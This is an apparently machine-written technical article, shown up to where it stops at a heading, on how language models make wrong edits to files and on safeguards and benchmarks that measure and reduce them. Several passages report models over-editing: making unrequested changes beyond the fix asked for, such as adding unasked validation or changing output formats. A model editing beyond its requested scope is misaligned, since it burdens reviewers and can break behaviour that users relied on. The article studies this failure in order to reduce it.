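# Reducing Wrong Edits by Language Models: Small Edit Scopes, Output Constraints, Domain Validators and Domain-Aware Wrappers

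## What counts as a wrong edit and where it can be stopped

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. People use these models to write new material and to edit existing material, such as a function in a codebase, a total in a spreadsheet or a line in a patient's record. According to *HyperEdit* (2025), a paper on instruction-based text editing, an edit must carry out what the user meant and leave the rest of the text alone. Models fall short on both requirements, and *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found that even frontier models damage documents over long workflows.

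Someone who builds an editing system has four main ways to reduce such errors. They can keep the edit small, restrict what the model may write, check the result against the rules of the domain, or put software that knows the domain between the model and the file. Each works against some errors and does nothing about others. (Researchers also speak of "model editing" when they change a model's own weights or stored knowledge. That is a separate subject.)

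### What an edit is

An edit starts with a file and a request to change it. The target is everything the request requires changing, including dependent content that must change with it. Protected content is everything in the file that the request gives no permission to change. An edit is wrong if it leaves any of the target unchanged, gives it a wrong value, or alters protected content.

A correct edit often has to change more than the request mentions. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) describes a business analyst who wants a correction to California's electricity total for January. The workbook has 20,705,477 MWh, but the approved records imply 20,075,477. A chart in the meeting slides and several written conclusions depend on the same number, so they need correcting along with the cell. The raw source records, the other states and the other months must stay the same. The aim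 is therefore to make every necessary change that the request allows, rather than the smallest possible edit.

Wu and Wu express this as two conditions. Call the starting files W₀ and the edited files Ŵ. Then a correct edit satisfies

- t(Ŵ) = 1 for every target check t, and
- q(Ŵ) ≡ q(W₀) for every observation q of protected content.

The sign ≡ stands for whatever comparison suits the task, which need not be byte-for-byte identity. An untouched file meets the preservation condition but fails the target condition, while a file rewritten from scratch around the right number may meet the target condition but fail preservation. In practice, it is hard to know what t and q should contain. Wu and Wu spell out the dependencies in each task's instructions, evidence and checks, but everyday requests rarely come with such a list.

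### Four kinds of error

A missed target, or under-editing, is a required change left wholly or partly undone. For example, an edit might change a report's rule so that a flight 15 minutes late counts as delayed, but leave the summary listing such a flight as on time. This error is easy to overlook because the passage named in the request reads correctly.

If the model finds the California cell but writes 20,057,477 into it, the analyst gets a wrong value in the right place. Consistency across the file does not rule out this error, because the workbook, the chart and the conclusions can all repeat the same wrong number.

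Protected content can be damaged in two ways, which Laban and colleagues call deletion, where content goes missing, and corruption, where it stays but becomes incorrect. A contract edit that sets a new payment deadline but drops the condition that the supplier must first send a compliant invoice is a deletion. Changing the butter in a recipe from 200 g to 800 g during an unrelated edit is a corruption. Some damage is not visible on the page. If a model replaces an AVERAGE formula with its current result, the displayed number is still right, but the cell no longer updates when its source data changes.

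The remaining error is over-editing, which *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) defines in code as a repair that works but changes more than the minimal fix requires. In the paper's opening example, a model fixed a one-line bug in a function by deleting five lines and inserting 60, including unrequested input validation and other handling. The result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

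Over-editing, the last case, counts as wrong whenever the user did not permit it, even if it is usually the mildest of the four. The extra validation might be useful, but when the user asked for a local repair, someone still has to read all 60 lines and work out whether they are safe, because the tests only cover the behaviour that somebody thought to test. In a refactoring job, a broad rewrite is the whole point, which is why Zhu and colleagues leave refactoring and new features out of their definition.

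An invented medication list puts the errors side by side. It has three entries:

```
1. Amoxicillin 500 mg: take 1 tablet twice daily for 7 days
2. Omeprazole 20 mg: take 1 capsule once daily for 7 days
3. Metformin 500 mg: take 1 tablet twice daily
```

The doctor extends the amoxicillin course. In entry 1, "take 1 tablet twice daily for 7 days" must become 10 days, and nothing else may change. The edit can go wrong like this:

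- Missed target: entry 1 still reads "for 7 days".
- Wrong value in the right place: entry 1 reads "for 14 days".
- Damage to protected content: entry 1 reads "take 1 tablet three times daily for 10 days", or the metformin entry has vanished.
- Over-editing that still works: entry 1 reads "take one tablet two times a day, for 10 days in total", which is the same instruction in new words.

One edit can contain several errors. A model that extends the omeprazole course instead of the amoxicillin course has both missed the target and damaged protected content. The boundary between the two also depends on what the file contains. If entry 1 included a quantity to dispense, "14 tablets", the target would include that number too, because two tablets a day for ten days makes 20. A model that changed only the duration would be under-editing.

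### Why rewriting a file puts all of it at risk

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), explains that the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. In the book's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the next token has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the". The system selects a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

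When a model rewrites the whole medication list to change one number, it generates the metformin entry the same way it generates the new "10", because that loop has no copy operation. The original entry in the model's context makes the right tokens very probable, but not certain.

Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, approximate the chance that T tokens all come out right as (1 − ε)^T, where ε is the small probability that any one token comes out wrong. At a hypothetical error rate of one token in 10,000, a 20-token line comes out right 99.8% of the time, a 5,000-token file about 61% of the time, and a 50,000-token file less than 1% of the time.

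The formula treats errors as independent and evenly spread, but each token depends on the ones before it, so one slip can lead to others. Laban and colleagues describe a few severe failures in their documents, separated by stretches of near-perfect reproduction. The formula is still a good guide to the direction of the effect, since regenerating more text exposes more of it to error, but it is too simple to predict an error rate.

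Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, identify two typical forms of copying error. In one, the model drifts mid-passage and writes a plausible but wrong token, as when "twice daily" becomes "three times daily". In the other, it keeps copying past the point where it should have stopped. During an edit, the second error could carry the old "7" into the new file, so a copying error can also produce a missed target. Long numbers are especially prone to copying errors. As Haque and colleagues point out, a number may span several tokens, and a wrong digit can't be detected from the digits around it, whereas grammar and meaning constrain the words of a sentence. A file with a wrong digit is usually still a valid file.

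Instead of regenerating the text, a model can write only the change. *Causal Edit Serialization* (Robinson, 2026) uses the example "She walk to school." A model can write out the whole corrected sentence, or it can write an instruction to replace "walk" with "walks", which an ordinary program then carries out. With the instruction, the model never outputs the other words, but the edit may be applied in the wrong place. An instruction that locates its target by quoting nearby text is ambiguous if that text appears twice, as "for 7 days" does in the medication list.

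### Where the safeguards sit

Most safeguards rely on a few ordinary programming tools. A parser uses a formal grammar to break text into parts, such as splitting a medication entry into medicine, strength, dose, frequency and duration. A schema specifies which fields a record must have and what type of value each may hold. A diff lists the differences between two versions of a file. Static analysis checks code for faults, such as undefined variables, without running it.

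The scope of an edit is chosen before generation, output constraints apply during it, validators check the result afterwards, and the wrapper surrounds all three steps. The table shows which errors each of these four can prevent or detect in principle.

| Safeguard | Missed target | Wrong value in the right place | Damage to protected content | Over-editing that still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
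| Edit scope | No | No | Outside the scope | Outside the scope |
| Output constraint | Rarely | Only if the value has a forbidden form | In fixed text | In fixed text |
| Validator | If it has the requested outcome, or a rule links the missed part to the rest | If it has the requested outcome, or the value breaks a rule | If it has the original file, or the damage breaks a rule | If it has the original file |
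| Wrapper | If it knows the dependency, or notices that nothing changed | If the value conflicts with data it holds | Where its operations cannot reach | Where its operations cannot reach |

Edit scope is the part of a file that the model may change. If a program gives the model only entry 1 and puts the answer back in the same place, nothing the model writes can change entries 2 and 3. The model can still make any error within entry 1. A scope can also be too narrow. If the quantity to dispense also needs updating but is stored elsewhere in the record, a model confined to entry 1 cannot change it, so the scope itself causes a missed target.

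An output constraint is a rule that limits what the model can write, such as a template, schema or grammar. A template is fixed text with blanks, called slots, that the model fills, usually with a value of a stated type, as in "take 1 tablet twice daily for [whole number] days". One way to enforce an output constraint is constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would make the output invalid at each step of generation. With this template the model cannot change the dose or the frequency, but 7 and 14 fit the slot as well as 10 does. A schema without fixed text protects less, because a record with "three times daily" in its frequency field also satisfies it. Constraints on edit instructions have the same limit. Robinson prevents them from using illegal addresses or overlapping passages, but a legal address can still point at the wrong word.

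A validator is a program that checks an edited file against the rules of its domain and accepts or rejects it. What it can detect depends on what it can compare the file with. With the edited file alone, it can find an entry that no longer parses or a duration of 100 days that exceeds the allowed maximum. If it also has the original file, a diff will show every change outside the target. The diff cannot separate damage from harmless rewording, since changing "two times daily" to "three times daily" or to "two times a day" shows up as changed text either way. A parser that extracts the meaning can do better. For example, Laban and colleagues' recipe parser treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal but detects a change to 800 g.

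To catch missed targets and wrong values reliably, a validator needs the requested outcome in a form it can compare, such as "amoxicillin, 10 days". But a program that already has this information could write the number itself. Models are useful mainly where the request is in free language and no program holds the answer, and there the validator has to rely on rules that cover only part of what "correct" means. It will therefore produce both false passes, where it accepts a wrong edit, and false alarms, where it rejects a correct one. Wu and Wu report a false alarm in which their checker rejected an exactly correct chart value of 20.075477 million because the reference had rounded it to 20.0755.

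The wrapper, which many papers call a harness, is the software between the model and the file. It supplies context, offers editing operations, and applies or refuses changes. The other safeguards run inside it, and it can add some of its own. A wrapper for medication lists might offer an operation that sets the duration of a given entry, so that the model doesn't write the sentence itself. It might also recalculate the quantity to dispense whenever a duration changes, which removes one source of under-editing. When a request fits two entries, it can prompt the user to choose between them before anything changes.

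"For 14 days" can get past all of these safeguards. It is in the right line, it is a whole number, it is a believable length for a course of antibiotics, and a duration-setting operation will accept it. The only evidence that it is wrong is the doctor's request, a sentence that the model has already misread or miscopied. Residual error means the wrong edits that remain after all safeguards have acted, and plausible wrong values in the right place are the most likely to be among them.

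## Measuring how often a model damages what it edits

Every safeguard takes work to build, and none prevents every kind of error. Before choosing any, it helps to know which errors a given model makes on the files in question, and how often. This is hard to measure because for most edits there is no correct version of the edited file to compare with, and writing one by hand for each of several hundred test edits is slow.

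Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid this problem in different ways. In DELEGATE-52, a model makes an edit and then undoes it, so the result can be compared with the original file. In OfficeEditBench, each request comes with a list of checks that the edited file has to pass. A team can use either method on its own files, but the two detect different errors.

### Making an edit and undoing it

Laban and colleagues released DELEGATE-52 in April 2026. Its documents include the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. A model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it receives those files and an instruction to merge them back into one ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger. If a transaction is missing or an amount has changed, at least one of the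 two edits went wrong.

This pair of edits is a round trip. Write s for the original document and ŝₙ for the document after n round trips, each starting from where the previous one ended. Counting every edit as one interaction, the reconstruction score after k interactions is

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝₙ), with n = k/2.

Here sim is a similarity function from 0 to 1, where 1 means the content is the same. The published scores are percentages. RS@20 compares the original with the result after ten round trips.

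The similarity function has to ignore harmless differences and react to important ones, so Laban and colleagues wrote a separate parser and scoring rule for each of the 52 domains. For recipes, the parser extracts the ingredients, the steps and the tips, and the rule combines how well each part matches the original:

sim = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips.

Suppose a recipe comes back with an ingredient list that matches at 0.9, all its steps intact and tips that match at 0.5. It scores 0.36 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.86. Shuffling the ingredient list does not lower the score. To calibrate each scoring rule, the researchers removed K of a document's N blocks and required the score to fall to 1 − K/N or lower.

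Having another model judge the similarity would be much easier than writing 52 parsers, so the researchers tried this with GPT 5.4. On pairs of documents of similar length, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.474 with the parser-based scores, which means they explained less than a quarter of the variation. The comparison treats the parser's score as the truth, so it can't show which of the two was right in a particular case. Model judges also tended to be too generous to documents that looked right but contained serious errors, which makes them poor tools for finding small but serious wrong edits.

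The full benchmark has 310 work environments. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, a set of reversible edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files (related documents that the edits don't need). The researchers put 19 models through ten round trips per environment. The models wrote out the edited files directly. Giving some of them basic tools did not raise their scores.

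### What was left after twenty edits

All 19 models lost content as the edits went on, and by the end they had lost about half of it on average. The table shows six of the models. A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers a document's score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with at least one critical failure | Share of all damage from critical failures |
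|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The top three models lost 25 points on average, so the paper's headline claim is that frontier models corrupt 25% of document content. The score measures how much of a document's content survives 20 edits in a row, not the share of edits that go wrong. The trade publication IT Brew therefore made a different claim when it reported that models corrupt data "about one-quarter of the time".

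A short test can also mislead someone choosing between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten.

Scores varied widely by type of file. In Python, 17 of the 19 models finished with a score of at least 98, the threshold at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work in a domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that threshold in only 11 of the 52 domains. In a separate analysis of single round trips with GPT 5.2, scores averaged 97.3 for science and engineering files but 89.9 for everyday documents such as calendars. Files with a lot of repeated structure scored slightly higher, and files that read like ordinary prose scored slightly lower. A model's record on code is therefore weak evidence of how well it will edit contracts.

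Longer documents were damaged more, as expected when a model has to regenerate more text. To isolate this effect, the researchers cut documents of about 10,000 tokens from five domains down to several smaller sizes and gave GPT 5.4 the same edits at every size. After 20 interactions, the 1,000-token versions scored 91.4 and the 10,000-token versions 59.9. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The paper calls this snowballing, which is a little strong, because ten times as many round trips produced only about five times the loss.

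Distractor files, which no edit required, also lowered scores. GPT 5.4 finished at 71.5 with them and 77.8 without them. The difference was only 0.4 points after a single round trip, so a quick test would have missed it. This is one of the easier problems to fix, since a wrapper can leave irrelevant files out of the model's context.

The researchers also separated missing content from altered content. They counted the elements in a document, such as ingredients or ledger entries, before and after a round trip. If n₀ is the original count, n₁ the new count and s the score, then

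- coverage = min(n₁/n₀, 1)
- deletion = 1 − coverage
- corruption = coverage − s.

For example, a list of 20 ingredients that comes back with 18 and a score of 0.7 has lost 0.1 to deletion and 0.2 to corruption. The method is rough, because if a model drops one ingredient and invents another, the count stays the same and the loss is counted as corruption. It also works only in the 38 domains where counting elements makes sense. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage for the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet.

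That shift makes errors harder to find. Shanti Greene, head of data science at the software company AnswerRocket, told IT Brew that word-count checks are worth using on documents that shouldn't change. A word count will reveal a missing paragraph, but not a change from 200 g of butter to 800 g.

### Why the failures cluster

Average scores fall smoothly from one round trip to the next, but the scores of individual documents don't. With GPT 5.4, critical failures lowered scores by an average of 26.4 points across all runs. Only 55.2% of runs had any critical failures, so those runs lost an average of about 48 points to them (26.4 / 0.552). Smaller losses totaled about 6 points per run. The final average of 71.5 is therefore mostly a mixture of documents with fairly little damage and documents that lost around half their score.

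GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in 13.9% of first round trips. If every later round trip carried the same risk, regardless of what had happened before, the share of runs with at least one critical failure after ten round trips would be

1 − (1 − 0.139)¹⁰ = 0.776,

or 77.6%. The observed share was 55.2%. At the opposite extreme, if certain documents always failed and the others never did, the share would have stayed at 13.9%. The truth is somewhere in between.

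The figures for each round trip show how the gap arises. Among runs with no critical failure so far, the risk of a first one was 13.9% in the first round trip. It averaged about 9% per round trip over the next five and about 4% over the last four.

One likely reason is that some documents and edits are harder than others. The hard ones fail early, so the runs that remain without a failure are increasingly the easy ones. Repetition probably matters as well, because a model that gets through an edit once will usually get through it again. The benchmark has 2,125 edit tasks, or about seven per environment, so most runs of ten round trips have to repeat some edits. Laban and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by having GPT 5.4 go through the same edit ten times. The final score was 87.1, against 66.9 when the edits rotated, although the two conditions had been nearly level after the first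 round trip.

The published figures don't show how much each reason contributes, but both reasons suggest that the risk depends largely on the particular combination of document and edit. For anyone testing their own files, trying a range of edits on 50 different contracts therefore shows much more about what will happen in use than repeating one edit 50 times on the same contract, which mostly measures the risk for that contract.

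The test also needs more than a handful of files. If the true rate of critical failures is 13.9%, a test of five random file-and-edit combinations has a 47% chance of finding none. It takes 20 to reduce that chance to 5%. The results should include the share of files with a large loss as well as the average score, and someone should read the files that failed. While building DELEGATE-52, the researchers found that a parser had rejected some correct outputs over minor formatting, and they had to repair the parsers before they could trust the low scores.

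### What a perfect round trip can hide

A round trip works well for finding damage to protected content but is much worse at finding missed targets and wrong values. In the earlier medication list example, the doctor extends the amoxicillin course from 7 days to 10, and the inverse instruction is to set it back to 7. The list returns to its original state and scores 100 if the model writes 14 days in the first step and 7 in the second, or if it ignores both instructions.

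Laban and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the score measures how well content survives editing, not the quality of any single edit. They reduced the risk by choosing edits that restructure the document, where an early mistake is hard to undo by accident. They also had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps by whether the model had attempted the instruction. The model had attempted at least part of it in 93.8% of steps, but only part of it in 16.7%. A half-finished edit is probably easier to reverse than a complete one, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

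Parsers that compare meaning also give full marks to harmless rewording. Over-editing needs a separate measure of edit size, such as excess edit distance.

Some edits, such as shortening a report or removing a clause, have no inverse because the original text can't be recovered from the result. In some cases the researchers could work around this by having the model keep a record, such as saving the original order of the sections to a file before sorting them, but they excluded plain deletion.

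*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) covers part of that gap, with 200 code edits that only require removing something. It also includes newer models than DELEGATE-52, whose most recent model dates from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the twelve models at 79.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 74.0%. Across all twelve, 69.8% of failures were incomplete deletions, where the model left in code it should have removed. GPT-5.6 Sol more often removed the right code but also deleted too much or edited elsewhere. The two tests are too different to infer how these models would do on DELEGATE-52, but the results show that newer models still make the kind of error that a round trip would tend to miss.

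Microsoft Research published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* in May 2026, in response to the attention its paper had received. The researchers describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long editing sequences with little human checking in between. It does not measure whether users got what they wanted or how capable a model is overall. For strong models, they report a loss of roughly 19–34% over 20 interactions, but less than 1% on average for Python. The 19–34% figure matches the range of the five best models in the paper.

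Another claim in the notes is that production systems can reduce the damage through verification loops, orchestration and domain-specific tools. This is plausible, but the notes contain no measurements to support it. The paper's experiments used only a basic set of tools, so they don't show whether the claim is true.

### Writing a contract for each edit

The alternative to a round trip is to define the requirements for a correct result in advance. For the medication list, a target check would require the duration in entry 1 to be 10 days. Checks on protected content would require the medicine, strength, dose and frequency in that entry, and everything in entries 2 and 3, to match the original. These checks catch the incorrect 14-day duration that a round trip would miss. They also catch a missing metformin entry.

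Wu and Wu built OfficeEditBench from contracts of this kind. Its 170 tasks involve Excel workbooks, PowerPoint presentations and Word documents. A result passes only if it meets every requirement:

A = ∏ⱼ 1[check j passes].

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails, so one failed check makes the whole product 0. On eight of the hard tasks, the contract also requires the agent to ask for clarification before editing.

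In September 2026, Wu and Wu froze and analysed results from three products: WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex. These are the numbers of complete contracts that each one satisfied:

| Product | Easy (50 tasks) | Medium (70 tasks) | Hard (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | 43 | 37 | 0 |
| Doubao | 29 | 35 | 0 |
| Codex | 42 | 44 | 0 |

Codex passed the target checks on all 50 easy tasks but satisfied only 42 contracts. In all eight failures, a hidden sheet named Lists was visible after the edit. Nobody had asked for that change, though the workbooks may still have been usable. The requested cells were correct, so a test that checked only those cells would have shown a 100% success rate.

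Partial scores can hide this kind of failure. An easy task gives 70 of its 100 points for the target and 10 each for a readable file, an intact structure and unchanged content elsewhere. The eight workbooks scored 90. As a result, Codex averaged 98.4 to WorkBuddy's 91.6, even though it satisfied one fewer contract.

A low strict score can come mostly from one file type. Doubao's 29 passes on the easy tasks included 19 of 20 Excel tasks and 9 of 10 Word tasks, but only 1 of 20 PowerPoint tasks. When a presentation failed the structure check, the checker could no longer match the slide objects with the originals, so it marked the target checks as failed too. The results therefore don't show whether the new text on those slides was correct.

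On the medium tasks, 49 of Codex's outputs met all the requirements for the requested change, but five of those damaged protected content. WorkBuddy had 45 outputs that met the requirements, and eight of them damaged protected content. Those eight were among WorkBuddy's 33 rejected outputs. Another eleven failed only on the requested change, and fourteen failed on the change and also damaged protected content.

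The hard tasks are much larger. Each requires coordinated changes to a workbook of at least 160,000 rows, a presentation and a document, using two or three evidence files and following rules about who has approved what. The three products delivered 46, 50 and 49 valid sets of files out of 50, but no set satisfied its contract.

Part of the explanation is the number of checks. Contracts for the hard tasks contained between 34 and 63 checks for each set of files delivered by Codex and Doubao. A system with a 98% chance of passing each of 50 independent checks would pass all of them only 36% of the time. Codex and Doubao were also far below 98%, averaging 43.8 and 35.1 out of 100 on the requested changes alone. Their overall averages of 51.3 and 43.5 are somewhat higher because preservation counts for 20% of the overall score on most hard tasks, and an untouched file earns all of it.

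Combining edits seems difficult even in smaller documents. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on edits in Word, and the strongest scored lower on tasks that combined several edits than on tasks that required one. *WordInferBench* (2026) scores the requested changes and separately evaluates the rest of the document.

### How far to trust the checks

OfficeEditBench doesn't support a ranking of the three products. Wu and Wu did not match the products' underlying models, budgets or number of attempts. WorkBuddy needed three attempts to deliver one of the easy tasks, and Doubao's hard results come from a corrected set after reruns. The reference answers are public, and it is unclear from the records whether every system worked without access to them. The 50 hard tasks also share only four source scenarios, which limits their variety. It is safer to compare measures within the same set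 of outputs, such as Codex's 50 correct targets and its 42 complete contracts.

No human reviewers judged whether the rejected files were acceptable, and some rejections look like false alarms. In one task, Codex gave the right figures in its speaker notes and stated that the calculation excluded four cancelled flights. The checker rejected the notes because they lacked a particular Chinese phrase meaning "already excluded". Five of WorkBuddy's Word documents failed on the easy tasks, reportedly because the software had renumbered the internal identifiers of text styles. Nobody has confirmed that explanation or checked whether a reader would notice any difference.

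Anyone writing contracts for their own files will face the same problem, and Wu and Wu describe a quick way to test the checks before using them on model output. For each easy task, they prepared three files: a correct edit, the unchanged original, and a correct edit with one unrelated change added. The checker accepted all 50 correct edits and rejected the other 100 files. If a contract rejects the correct edit or accepts either of the other two files, its results on model output are unreliable.

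Passing this test doesn't show how the checker treats correct edits that the contract's author didn't anticipate, such as a legitimate paraphrase or an equivalent formula. To find out, Wu and Wu propose having two qualified reviewers inspect a random sample of outputs without seeing the checker's verdicts, but they have not carried out this study. The sample must include both accepted and rejected files, because reviewing only the rejected ones would reveal false alarms but miss wrong edits that the checker accepted.

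## Keeping the edit small

A model that changes less of a file has fewer chances to damage it. Someone setting up an editing system chooses which region of the file the model may change, how to ask it to leave the rest alone, what format it should write the change in, and how a program will block changes outside the region. People who train their own model can also reward it for making small edits.

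Most of the evidence comes from fixing bugs in code. Researchers can plant a bug in a working program, so they know how small the right repair is.

### Measuring how much an edit changes

Zhu and colleagues took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems with tests, and planted one or two small bugs in each. For example, they turned a `<` into a `<=`, shifted a list index by one or reversed a sort order. They kept a function only if it then failed its tests. The minimal repair is known because it simply undoes what they planted. Half of these repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

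Their measure starts from token edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence of tokens into another. Dividing by the token count of the longer version gives a distance d between 0 and 1. If C is the corrupted function, G the known repair and M the model's repair, the excess edit distance is

E(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

Suppose a 40-token function needs one token replaced. The known repair has a distance of 1/40 = 0.025 from the corrupted function. A model instead adds 20 tokens and replaces five, so its 60-token version has a distance of 25/60 = 0.417. The excess is 0.417 − 0.025 = 0.392. In a 600-token function, the same 25 changes would give an excess of about 0.04, so scores from files of very different lengths aren't comparable.

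Zhu and colleagues also measured added cognitive complexity, a score that rises when a repair has more branches, loops or nesting than the known repair.

Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of repairs to test whether the measures match what developers care about. Both repairs in a pair passed the tests, and the developers didn't know which model had written each one. Where a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the lower excess distance easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Added complexity matched their preferences only about 70% of the time. In a separate check, one annotator read 100 passing repairs with a high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and four were unclear. These are small studies, but they suggest that a high excess usually means over-editing.

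*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) counts lines instead of tokens. Its precision is the share of edited lines that were necessary, and its recall is the share of planted bugs that the model fixed. To find the necessary lines, the benchmark starts from the correct repair, swaps in the model's version of one fix at a time and runs the tests. It then looks for the smallest part of the model's fix that still passes. A model that fixes a one-line bug by changing ten lines, nine of them needlessly, gets 100% recall and 10% precision.

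### What models change without being asked

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and reasoning mode. When the prompt simply asked for the function to be fixed, the average excess was 0.195, ranging from 0.060 for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning to 0.438 for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. A model with a high pass rate can still have a large excess. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort passed the tests on 82.3% of the functions, but its excess was 0.299, about four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Extended reasoning reduced over-editing in some models and increased it in others. Larger models did not always over-edit less. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

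Newer models still over-edit. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,205 programs with planted single-line bugs. Its repairs passed the tests for 86.1% of the programs, but only 61.5% of the lines it edited were necessary. When told to fix 1,512 programs that had no bug, it left 48% unchanged and broke 9.3%. It therefore makes sense to confirm that a program has a bug, for instance with a failing test, before asking a model to fix it.

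More attempts and more feedback don't seem to make edits smaller. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, models that could revise their answer up to three times passed more tests and fixed more bugs, but their precision stayed about the same or fell. Claude Code, with access to the tests and their error messages, reached a precision of only about 50%.

Zhu and colleagues sorted the unnecessary changes in 530 repairs into types. The repairs came from five frontier models, passed the tests, and had an excess of at least 0.5. One repair can belong to several types.

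| Type | Share of repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Adding JSON parsing and checks for unusual numbers when one condition needed fixing |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Replacing a simple count with new dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Writing one JSON array where the original wrote one record per line |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Adding labels, a legend and a grid to a plot |
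| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Adding a hard-coded word list in case a resource is missing |

GPT-5.5 assigned the labels. When five models labelled a separate sample, they agreed well on most types but only moderately on contract drift.

Contract drift is probably the most harmful type, because it often breaks protected behaviour. If another program reads the output one record at a time, it will fail on a JSON array. The function's own tests didn't catch this.

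### Choosing the region

The region should be the smallest part of the file that contains the whole target. In a document this is often a sentence, a clause or a table row, and in code it is often a statement or a function. Complete units work better than a fixed number of lines because the model then receives and returns something well formed. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a parser to find the smallest block of code around a change, such as a loop or a function. If the same text also occurs elsewhere in the file, the method widens the region to the neighbouring blocks and then to the enclosing one.

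A user can select the region to edit, a search can find it, or a model can propose it in a separate step. If the region doesn't contain the target, the edit fails no matter how well the model writes. Whether a narrow region helps therefore depends on how reliably the system finds the right one.

The copying formula from earlier gives a rough estimate of when a narrow edit is better than rewriting the whole file. At one error in 10,000 tokens, a 5,000-token file came out right 61% of the time and a 20-token line 99.8% of the time. If the system finds the right line with probability p, the narrow edit succeeds with probability 0.998p, which is better than rewriting the file whenever p is above 0.61. At one error in a million tokens, rewriting the file works 99.5% of the time, so the system would have to find the right line more than 99.5% of the time to do better. This comparison favors the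 full rewrite because it assumes that a model given the whole file always finds the target. Narrow edits help most with weaker models and long files. With a strong model and a short file, a careless search for the right line can cause more errors than the narrow edit prevents.

Finding the fault also seems to be a large part of fixing it. Zhan and colleagues read the reasoning that eight models wrote before their repairs and found that every model fixed more bugs on tasks where its reasoning quoted each faulty line word for word. This is only a correlation, since easy bugs are easier both to quote and to fix.

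The model can read more than the region it is allowed to change. To extend the right prescription, it may need to read the doctor's note and the whole medication list, even if it can only write to entry 1. The extra material should be relevant, because unrelated files lowered scores over long sequences of edits in DELEGATE-52.

### Asking the model to leave the rest alone

The easiest safeguard to add is an extra sentence or clause in the request. Zhu and colleagues' plain request ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." In the other version, they added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" and changed nothing else.

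Across the 50 combinations, the average excess fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. Added complexity fell by 26.6%, and the pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. The excess fell in all 50 combinations, and the pass rate rose in 40.

Asking a model to change less leads to more working repairs, probably because every unnecessary change is another chance to break something. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* examined repairs that contained some correct edits but failed the tests. In 39.2% of them, the model had fixed all the planted bugs but introduced a new error.

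The wording affects how small the edits get. Zhu and colleagues tried several versions with Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction added to the request | Pass rate | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |

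The best and worst pass rates differ by only nine functions out of 400, so the table is better evidence about edit size than about correctness. The three-line limit also suited these tasks, because no known repair changed more than two lines. A model that followed the same instruction on an edit that needs ten lines would leave it unfinished.

An instruction to preserve the original can also make results worse. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for minimal changes to programs in Python and in Verilog, a hardware design language. GPT-4's pass rate rose from 84.5% to 86.9% in Python but fell from 69.5% to 56.0% in Verilog. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved in both. These are old models, but the results are good reason to test the instruction on one's own files before relying on it.

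Even where the instruction works, a lot of over-editing remains. With it, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort still had an excess of 0.159, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.7 without it. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision below 20% on a sample of the tasks when it wasn't asked for minimal edits. When it was asked, it reached 39.7% on the full set of single-line bugs, so most of the lines it edited were still unnecessary. An instruction makes large edits less likely but does not prevent them.

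### Choosing an edit format

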